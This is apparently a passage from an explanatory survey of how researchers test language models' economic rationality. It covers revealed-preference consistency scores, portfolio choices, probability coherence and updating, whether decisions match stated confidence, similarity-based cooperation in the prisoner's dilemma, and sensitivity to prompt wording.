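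More rounds make a test much harder to pass by chance, because 25 rounds contain 300 pairs of choices to compare. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider their decisions jointly or one at a time, random choices would pass one small test 43% of the time and another 9% of the time. They would pass two of the full tests at most twice in ten million attempts. Forgiving two errors raises the 9% to 41%. A tester who accepts a CCEI of 0.95 should therefore check how often random choosers reach 0.95, as well as how often they reach 1.

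Andrews suggests that GARP may be a stricter test in richer settings than the usual two goods. More rounds should make it stricter, but more goods might not. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) relates the chance that random spending reveals a preference to the number of goods. A simple case shows why the number matters. Suppose a shop sells 100 goods, half at a price of 1 and half at 2, and the prices then swap. A random chooser with 10 to spend will spend about 5 on each half, which buys 5 units of the cheap goods and 2.5 of the expensive ones. At the swapped prices this bundle costs 12.5, which is over budget. The bundle bought after the swap would also be over budget at the original prices, so the two purchases can't conflict, and the random chooser passes.

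### GPT-3.5 goes shopping

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this kind on a language model. In each of 25 rounds, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two commodities at random prices. They used four pairs of commodities: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times. The prompt asked the model to use its best judgment and choose what it liked most, so it contained no decision rule.

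Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version had no GARP violation at all. The test had plenty of power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed. The researchers also gave the tasks to 347 people. These are the average CCEI scores:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
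| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded prompts stated how many points one unit cost, where the original prompts stated how many units one point bought. The budgets were the same, but the model's scores fell in every domain. The last column shows the results when the model chose from a list of 11 bundles. People's scores also fell under both changes, though by less. Anyone claiming that GPT-3.5 was more rational than people would therefore have to specify the wording.

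The original version is now too easy to separate one good model from another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and both models' scores averaged at least 0.994.

### Habits that pass

An agent that always spends everything on the first good satisfies GARP, because it behaves like someone who wants only that good. Since a habit like this could produce high scores, Chen, Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. It did, with average correlations between −0.95 and −0.99, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

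This second check doesn't rule out every habit either. An agent that answers "50 points each" in every round without reading the prices buys 50/p units of a good with price p, so its purchases fall as the price rises. Its correlation is exactly −1 and its CCEI is 1.

GPT-3.5 was not doing this. The researchers fitted a utility function to its choices with two parameters, α for the weight on one of the commodities and ρ for how readily the model switched to the cheaper one. In the food task, the estimates imply that the model spent nearly twice as much on a food that cost half as much. But a different shortcut would produce similar estimates. If one point buys 4 units of A or 2 units of B, an agent could divide its points between A and B in the ratio 4 to 2. This would give α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 in all four domains. The model's estimates for α ran from 0.501 to 0.512, compared with 0.513 to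 0.735 for people. Its estimates for ρ ran from 0.466 to 0.520, compared with 0.330 to 0.981 for people. The match doesn't prove that the model used the shortcut, but the shortcut would explain why its estimates were so similar for choices as different as meat or tomatoes and money now or later.

### Tests from representation theorems

Afriat's theorem is a *representation theorem*, a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective could have produced it. Andrews, an economist at MIT, argues that these theorems are a good basis for testing language models. Many tests check a few selected properties, so an agent that passes one might fail another. If the axioms are necessary and sufficient, an agent that satisfies them can't fail any further test of the same standard on the same data. The tester also doesn't need an answer key and can easily generate thousands of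 problems.

Andrews applies the idea to stated probabilities, purchases, and choices that depend on both beliefs and preferences. The last case uses a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The example of the depositor's bank illustrates what the theorem adds to GARP. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays 1 if the bank survives and one that pays 1 if it fails. When both cost 1, the agent buys 6 survival tickets and 4 failure tickets. When the price of a failure ticket rises to 2, the agent buys 2 survival and 4 failure tickets.

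These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 14 at the new prices, more than the agent could spend. But no fixed belief about the bank explains them if the agent is risk-neutral or cautious. At equal prices, the agent chose more money after survival than after failure, which implies a belief that survival is at least as likely as failure. Later it chose more money after failure even at twice the price, which implies that failure is at least twice as likely as survival. Andrews found no tests of this kind on language models, although they would suit agents that make decisions under risk.

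Andrews also proposes training models to reduce their violations. This could make the models more useful, but a high score on the same kind of problem would then mainly show that the training had worked.

### Portfolio choices in a single token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) for each portfolio, and the model had to answer with one token, A or B. The researchers read the scores of the two tokens directly for the seven open models and relied mostly on repeated answers for the five commercial ones.

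Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The models also ranked sets of three portfolios consistently in 86% to 100% of the cases that tested this. They did much worse when only the presentation changed. When labels A and B refer to the same portfolio, an indifferent agent should choose each half the time, but nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one label.

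The researchers also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.122 (a fifteenfold change in the odds) to 0.920. Such a change often doesn't alter which portfolio the agent prefers, so it matters most when the agent is close to indifferent.

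The good scores may not generalise, for two reasons. First, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels the preference for a label. This is appropriate for measuring an underlying taste for risk, but an agent at work usually sees the options in one order. Second, the models could not reason before answering. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the classic conditions under which choices between gambles maximise some expected utility. Models that reasoned longer did substantially better.

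The study also shows how little consistency settles about an agent's aims. Buchanan and Foster described each model's preferences with the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Take a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier one is better if β is below 0.0057. By these estimates, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would choose it and Mistral's Ministral 3 would choose the safer one, although both models ranked portfolios consistently at least 95% of the time. The researchers could also train a model to adopt a value of β that they had picked in advance. A consistent agent might be far too cautious for its owner, or might be pursuing something its owner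 would never want.

### Do assigned roles make agents less consistent?

Andrews recommends giving the agent one role for each batch of questions, because a model may reasonably choose differently when playing a cautious pensioner than when playing a gambler. This does not settle whether playing a role makes the model's choices within that role less consistent.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that consistency falls sharply when an agent is given a specialist role. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the average CCEI was 0.916 for a basic agent, 0.298 for an agent in the role of an economist and 0.127 for one in the role of a biotechnology expert. These numbers are hard to trust. The basic agent has 99 GARP violations despite its fairly high CCEI. Wen also gives an average of 0.873 for GPT, citing Chen, Liu and colleagues, whose own baseline averages are all above 0.99.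 The score of 0.127 is extremely low, since even an agent that spent everything on the more expensive good in both rounds of the example above would score 0.5. Misread replies or unspent points could produce such a score, and would be worth ruling out before attributing it to the role.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner comparison. They gave four models 14 different personas, including occupations with lists of typical duties, and ran each combination 100 times. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the CCEI. Occupations did change how the models behaved in other economic games, so the models were not ignoring them. This suggests that a role can change an agent's preferences without making its choices less consistent. However, Wang and colleagues did not test o1-mini.

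### Broader batteries

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides rationality into 64 "elements of rationality", from addition to game theory and group decisions, and includes prompts for generating multiple-choice questions on 49 of them. It also maps which elements depend on others. For example, finding a best response requires maximising utility, which requires computing an average. If an agent fails at the harder task, the tester can look for the step where it went wrong, which a CCEI of 0.8 does not reveal.

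Scoring an agent's choices requires a right answer to every question. Raman and colleagues take theirs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and, where these leave the answer open, from risk neutrality. The cautious depositor who withdraws at 8.5% would therefore lose a mark for risk aversion, which the axioms allow. The researchers say they chose risk neutrality as a simple reference point, not because it is right in every case. Their scores for 14 models are now out of date. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but it did no better than guessing on questions about best responses and anything harder. It had also written the questions, which may have helped it.

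*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory. It separates theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns decisions. Some of its tests are questionnaires in which people normally describe themselves, so a model gains points for rating itself as a careful thinker. Such a rating is weak evidence about how the model decides.

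Most of the models scored below people in game theory and above them in "collective rationality". A habit of cooperating, rather than a split between two abilities, could explain much of this pattern. The game-theory score rewards defection in one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in line with standard theory. The collective score rewards efficient outcomes in games such as the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is beneficial. An agent that always cooperated would do badly on the prisoner's dilemmas in the game-theory score and well on the one in the collective score, even if it couldn't tell them apart. Results for the separate games are therefore more useful than an overall score. Zhou and colleagues also warn that models may have seen the questionnaires in training.

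### Do the axioms suit language models?

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the standard itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they reject the view that a rational AI system must maximise expected utility. They argue that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function, and that each system should meet standards suited to its task and role. Suppose one agent manages savings for a retired client and a young one, and takes more risk for the young client. Its pooled choices might well violate GARP even though it was doing its job properly. Testing each role separately, as Andrews suggests, deals with this case but leaves open the broader claim that some well-designed systems need no utility function even within a role.

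Another doubt about the budget tasks is that a language model has nothing at stake in them. A shopper who overspends on tomatoes has less money for meat, but GPT-3.5 was dividing points that it would never receive. Researchers also disagree about whether models have coherent values of their own. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues that found increasingly coherent values in larger models, and a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence under closer testing.

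The case for the standard is stronger when it rests on the interests of the person who relies on the agent. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who showed that others can exploit language models' inconsistent preferences through money pumps. The agent's owner then loses money whether or not the model has a utility function. A customer whose agent withdraws at a 5% risk and stays at 8% has received the wrong decision at least once, whatever the customer's attitude to risk.

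## Whether agents use the information they are given

The consistency tests described so far put every relevant number in the prompt. An agent that reads reports about a bank has to estimate a probability from the text before it can use the payoffs to decide. An agent that skips this step and always answers STAY would still pass a consistency test, as would agents with the fixed habits described earlier.

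To find out whether an agent uses information, testers ask it for probabilities as well as choices. The agent's probabilities may contradict one another, or it may change them by the wrong amount when evidence arrives. It may also state a sensible probability and then choose as if it had stated a different one. These failures need different fixes, because better forecasting would help an agent that misjudges evidence but not one that ignores its own forecasts.

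### What a warning is worth

*Bayes' rule* gives the correct probability after new evidence:

P(fails | warning) = P(warning | fails) × P(fails) / P(warning)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that 4% of banks like the depositor's fail, and that a warning appears for 80% of the banks that fail and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such banks, 40 fail, and 32 of these have a warning. Of the 960 that don't fail, 192 also have a warning. So 32 of the 224 banks with a warning fail, and the probability of failure after a warning is 1/7, or about 14%.

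The depositor's threshold for withdrawing was 1/11, so the warning should move a risk-neutral depositor from staying to withdrawing. The absence of a warning is also informative, because only 8 of the 776 banks without one fail, about 1%.

People often overlook the 4% and answer something close to 80%, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people do. The depositor's choice would not reveal the mistake, because withdrawing is the better choice at both 14% and 80%. If withdrawing paid only 80, the threshold would be 25/55, or about 45%, so a depositor should leave the money in at 14% and withdraw it at 80%.

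### Coherence and the Dutch book

Probabilities are *coherent* when they obey the basic rules of probability. No probability is negative, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. An agent that gives the bank a 14% chance of failing and a 90% chance of surviving is incoherent, because exactly one of these must happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% rather than 104%.

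A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that exploits incoherent probabilities, as a money pump exploits incoherent preferences. If each stated probability is the price at which the agent would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, this agent would pay 0.14 for a ticket on the bank failing and 0.90 for a ticket on it surviving. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the agent spends 1.04 and gets back 1.

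Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, a stricter version of an event can't be more likely than a looser one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question went into a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of neither at 88%. When related questions shared one chat, so the model could see its earlier answers, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

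The separate-chat figures probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even tiny deviations and sampled each answer at random, so a model whose forecasts varied by a point or two between chats would often fail. Still, 35% and 88% add up to 123%, well over 100%. Many agents also work under the harder separate-chat condition, because their harness starts a new chat for each decision.

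Coherence is a weak requirement. An agent that gives every bank a 50% chance of failing and a 50% chance of surviving is coherent, but its probabilities don't help a depositor choose between banks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires coherence of anything inside a model that we would call a belief, but argues that coherence alone is not enough to identify one.

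### Moving by the right amount

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a game in which the proteins and laboratory tests are invented, so the case can't have appeared in the model's training data. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact statistics that link each protein to each test result, so every step has a correct answer.

In one case, the test result was about 29 times as likely for one protein as for the only other serious candidate, so the correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B, answering without written reasoning, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It picked the right protein but updated its probabilities as if the result were less than twice as likely for that protein as for the other. With reasoning, it gave the correct figures. Over 40 runs, each of the five models that answered without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points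 less probability on the true protein, on average, than a program using Bayes' rule. With reasoning, Gemma matched the program.

A harder version of the game has no exact formula, so the answer has to come from simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but could not run code. In one case it described a simulation it had not run and gave a probability of 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Once it could run Python, all four of its probabilities for that case were within two percentage points of the correct ones. Testing without tools may therefore evaluate a much weaker agent than the one a customer would use.

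ProteinWorld supplies the strength of the evidence, but real reports about a bank don't come with known probabilities like the depositor's 80% and 20%. One check that doesn't need those numbers is whether an agent's beliefs move in a predictable direction. A rational agent can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average, because it would then have reason to change it already. For example, before looking for a warning, the depositor has a 22.4% chance of ending up at a probability of 14.3% and a 77.6% chance of ending up at about 1%, which average out to exactly the starting 4%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this idea to beliefs that a second model extracted from written reasoning. Every model tested overreacted to incoming data, and the first results seem to have replaced most of the model's initial beliefs. A depositor agent with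 this fault would treat the first rumour as nearly conclusive.

### From a probability to a choice

Even a correct probability helps only if the agent acts on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide the cost of a bad decision into two parts. *Belief loss* is the cost of acting on the stated probability when that probability is wrong. The *optimisation residual* is the further cost, or gain, from departing from the action that the stated probability implies. After the warning, staying pays 105 − 55/7 on average, about 97.1, which is 2.9 less than withdrawing. The costs for four possible agents are:

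| Stated probability | Choice | Belief loss | Residual | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Stay | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 14% | Stay | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4% | Withdraw | 2.9 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 14% | Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that forecasts 4% and withdraws would get full marks on a test that scored only choices, even though it should have stayed given its own forecast.

Sun and colleagues showed models a set of past cases with known outcomes, asked for the probability in a new case, and separately asked for decisions at nine cost levels. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they could reason. As the cases gained more features, these models began to lose value, mostly through belief loss. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action that followed from the probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied that probability.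 Sun and colleagues also found that training models only on probabilities did not necessarily improve their decisions, while training them only on decisions improved their decisions but not their stated probabilities.

This method requires the tester to set the costs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, assume nothing about the agent's preferences. They mainly require the stated probability to include all the information about the outcome that the agent's choice reveals. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 banks a 10% chance of failing and withdraws its money from half of them, and those banks fail twice as often as the others. The agent has used information that its stated probabilities left out. They also require choices to shift in only one direction as the stated probability rises.

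Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases in each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the main test, but mostly by a little. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. Choices clearly shifted with the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly went against this pattern in one. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily have coherent probabilities, so a tester needs to check both.

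Some of these failures may be harmless. An agent that reports both 8% and 12% as "10%", but withdraws above 9%, would fail the main condition while deciding well. Another possible cause is that the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate chats, to keep one answer from influencing the other. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore arrive at different probabilities in two chats, each consistent with the choice it makes in that chat.

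*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that neither explanation covers. Models could answer or skip exam questions, scoring 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for skipping and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models still answered almost every question as the penalty rose to 100. At penalties of 10 or more on a very hard exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and its decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference.

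*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Models deciding whether to accept paid contracts chose approximately rationally, given their stated chances of success. That analysis allowed for different attitudes to risk, but caution can't explain why the two results differ, because a cautious agent would skip more exam questions. It seems more likely that models have a strong trained habit of answering questions, which a contract offer does not trigger. Stated confidence may also reflect this habit. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

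The choices of the strongest recent models fit their probabilities much more closely. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting of scientific experiments. Some questions posed the same decision in different forms, such as an instruction to act if the probability is above 10% and a bet that wins 9 or loses 1. GPT-5.6 Terra switched its choices close to the instructed threshold, while weaker models were further off. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for predicting an answer as all the model's other answers combined. Asking such a model for its probability is therefore a reasonable way to measure the belief it acts on, at least in single decisions like these.

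### Risks in words and risks in samples

An agent may be told that 4% of banks fail, or it may be given a list of banks showing which ones failed. People often choose differently when they learn about a risk from experience rather than from stated odds. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between two gambles. Half the versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and the others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. They also varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. They ran each version ten times per model and compared the choices with those that maximise the expected payoff.

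The leading models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained for reasoning, correlated with the maximiser's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. When given lists of outcomes, all the leading models chose less like the maximiser. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and dramatic for the conversational ones. People chose slightly more like the maximiser. Smaller open models changed a great deal, including most of those trained for reasoning.

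Part of such a gap can be rational. If 4% of banks fail, a list of 20 banks will contain no failures 44% of the time and two or more failures 19% of the time. A depositor who sees two failures in 20 and knows nothing else could reasonably put the risk at 10% and withdraw, although staying is the better choice at the true rate. Testers should therefore score the choice against the list the agent saw. Many models came closer to the maximiser with 100 outcomes than with 20, as expected if sampling error played a part. But sampling error can't explain why conversational models changed so much more than reasoning models on the same task. The most likely reason is that conversational models were worse at extracting the odds from the list.

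The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the researchers chose pairs on which people tend to choose differently from the maximiser. People's low score therefore doesn't measure how well they handle risk in general.

### Graded information and placebos

An agent that withdraws after a warning may be weighing the evidence or reacting to an alarming word. A *graded-information test* distinguishes these by changing the strength of the evidence in steps while keeping everything else fixed. For the depositor, a tester could keep the warning itself unchanged and vary how often it appears for sound banks:

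| Warning appears for failing banks | Warning appears for sound banks | Probability of failure after a warning | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 25% | Withdraw |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | Withdraw |
| 80% | 40% | 7.7% | Stay |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | Stay |

A warning that is equally common for sound and failing banks carries no information, so a test that uses one is a *placebo condition*. As in a drug trial, it measures how much of the response comes from receiving a warning at all rather than from the information in it. An agent that withdraws in this condition is probably reacting to the word "warning".

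In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used both methods in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They tested nine models and sampled each decision ten times.

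With no mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given similarity scores, six models moved from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70% cooperation at a score of 80% and then fell back to zero. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose. With ten samples, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 points, so the exact height of Claude's peak is uncertain, but the fall from 70% to zero is far too large to be chance.

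Two further conditions tested whether the models responded to the meaning of the score. In one, the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen still sometimes cooperated. That prompt may have led the models to consider for the first time that the other agent could resemble them, so it is an imperfect placebo. In a cleaner control, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely disregarded them, though when the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

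In the die-roll condition, a model makes a mistake if it cooperates more when the dice matched more often, because the match rate is irrelevant to what the other agent will do. Cooperating is not itself a mistake, since the model might have other reasons to expect the other agent to think alike, but those reasons are the same whether the dice matched 10% of the time or 90%. A tester can therefore detect the mistake only by running this placebo at several match rates.

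### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate at high scores, as the six models did. *Causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends defecting at every score because defecting yields one more point whatever the other agent does.

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by the results it should expect, given that it takes that action. If two agents usually decide alike, one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. If they make the same choice with probability s, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s, and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Cooperating is better when s is above 75%.

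This calculation takes a score of 80% to mean that the two agents make the same choice 80% of the time. The score could also mean an 80% chance that the other agent follows this agent's reasoning, and otherwise makes up its own mind. If it then defects, cooperating pays 2s and defecting pays 1, so the threshold drops to 50%. Kundu and colleagues found both calculations in the models' written reasoning. The recommendations are:

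| Similarity score | Causal theory | Evidential theory, same choice | Evidential theory, shared reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| 60% | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| 80% | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 100% | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Changing the payoffs helps distinguish the two evidential calculations. Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated. This lowers the threshold to 60% if the score means making the same choice, and to 20% if it means sharing the reasoning. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%, which fits only the second meaning.

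GPT-5.4 mini's choices fit causal decision theory, and those of the six models roughly fit the evidential theory. Claude Haiku's fit neither, because a causal agent would never have started to cooperate and an evidential one would not have stopped when similarity became complete. At 80% similarity, Claude sometimes wrote out the evidential calculation, comparing an expected 1.6 points from cooperating with 1.4 from defecting. At 100%, it wrote that defection is dominant and that an identical reasoner would see this too. Switching between the two kinds of reasoning in this way is open to criticism whichever theory is right.

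### Fixing the standard before seeing the data

A tester who chose the standard of rationality after seeing these results could make almost any model look good, so good results would not be evidence of rationality. Someone impressed by GPT-5.4 mini could adopt causal decision theory and count the six cooperators as irrational. Someone who preferred the cooperators could adopt evidential decision theory. Even then, a model that defected at 60% could be right or wrong depending on what the tester later decided the score meant.

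The tester should therefore write down the theory, the meaning of the information and the expected switching point before running the test. For example, Kundu and colleagues developed their formal model of similarity, which puts the threshold at 50%, to capture behaviour they had already observed, including the response to changed payoffs. The model describes that behaviour usefully, but its fit to the same data is not an independent test. They also leave open whether an ideal agent ought to reason this way.

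Fixing a disputed standard in advance doesn't make it correct, and the opinions of models can't settle the dispute. Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, but the training against copies described earlier had the opposite effect on Kimi K2.6. A tester can name both theories in the plan without choosing between them, provided that the plan requires an agent to follow one of them at every score. The plan can also include cases where the theories agree. For example, both recommend defecting at a similarity of 10% with the original payoffs, and neither allows an agent to cooperate more because two sets of dice happened to match.

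## Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Even with the standard fixed in advance, a tester has to pick one of many equally accurate ways to describe the problem. A rational agent should make the same choice whichever description it reads, a requirement called *description invariance*. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ranked it with dominance as one of the two essential principles of rational choice, ahead of the more disputed axioms behind expected utility.

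People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. Among respondents who read these figures as numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

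Such violations can cost people money. In another experiment, most people chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When people saw the combined gambles, they always chose the better one.

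Tversky and Kahneman point out that a chooser can satisfy invariance either by converting every description into one standard form before evaluating it or by ranking options by their expected monetary value. A depositor who always works out 105 − 55p and compares it with 100 is unaffected by framing, as long as they get the same p from each description.

### Format, paraphrase and new information

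Testers change prompts in three ways that have different implications for rationality:

| Kind of change | Example | Should the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "A) Stay" becomes "1. Stay" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "a 5% chance of failing" becomes "a 95% chance of surviving" | Yes |
| New information | "a bank" becomes "a bank that has been in the news" | Not necessarily |

A wording variant leaves the options, payoffs and information unchanged, so only format changes and paraphrases produce one. It can be hard to tell a paraphrase from a change that adds information. For example, the two percentages in the table are mathematically equivalent, but a friend who chooses to mention failure may be hinting that you should worry about it. Naming a famous experiment in the prompt also adds information, since it points to answers other people have given.

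### One changed number can change the whole situation

Changing a single number in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products. They varied the product's price from zero to twice the usual price. When they raised it, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer time until the product expired.

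These associations are reasonable in ordinary shopping data, because an expensive shop probably charges more for everything. In an experiment they are a confound, because the tester means to change one price and the model responds as if the shop's other prices had changed too. In a survey of about 1,000 people, willingness to buy fell as the price rose, but in the model's answers it rose at first and then fell.

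Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguity. A prompt that gives a price can be read as a question about what a shopper would do if an experimenter set that price, or about what shoppers do when they happen to find it. The two questions have different correct answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

The depositor example has the same problem. Suppose a tester raises the payment for staying from 105 to 130. Staying now pays 130 − 80p on average, so a risk-neutral depositor should stay unless p is above 37.5%. The tester therefore expects more agents to stay. But a bank that offers such a high return may be desperate for money. If the new offer raises an agent's estimate of p from 5% to 40%, staying is worth only 98 to that agent, so it should withdraw, and the tester would record that sensible choice as a mistake.

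Adding details to the prompt can prevent such inferences, but it can also distort the choice. When Gui and Toubia specified a competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Adding facts about each shopper made the simulation more accurate at first, then less accurate.

Gui and Toubia prefer to reveal the experiment by telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. Their revised prompt reduced the error in predicting human choices for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so the disclosure may not account for all of the improvement. In the depositor's prompt, a tester could say that a computer drew the payoffs at random and that they carry no information about the bank. This sentence should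 appear in every version of the prompt so that it cannot account for a difference between them.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring?

The best-known early study of prompt format is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They varied only details such as spacing, capital letters, separators and the numbering of options in 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They defined the *spread* as the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Across models and tasks, the median spread over ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, but the spread reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison.

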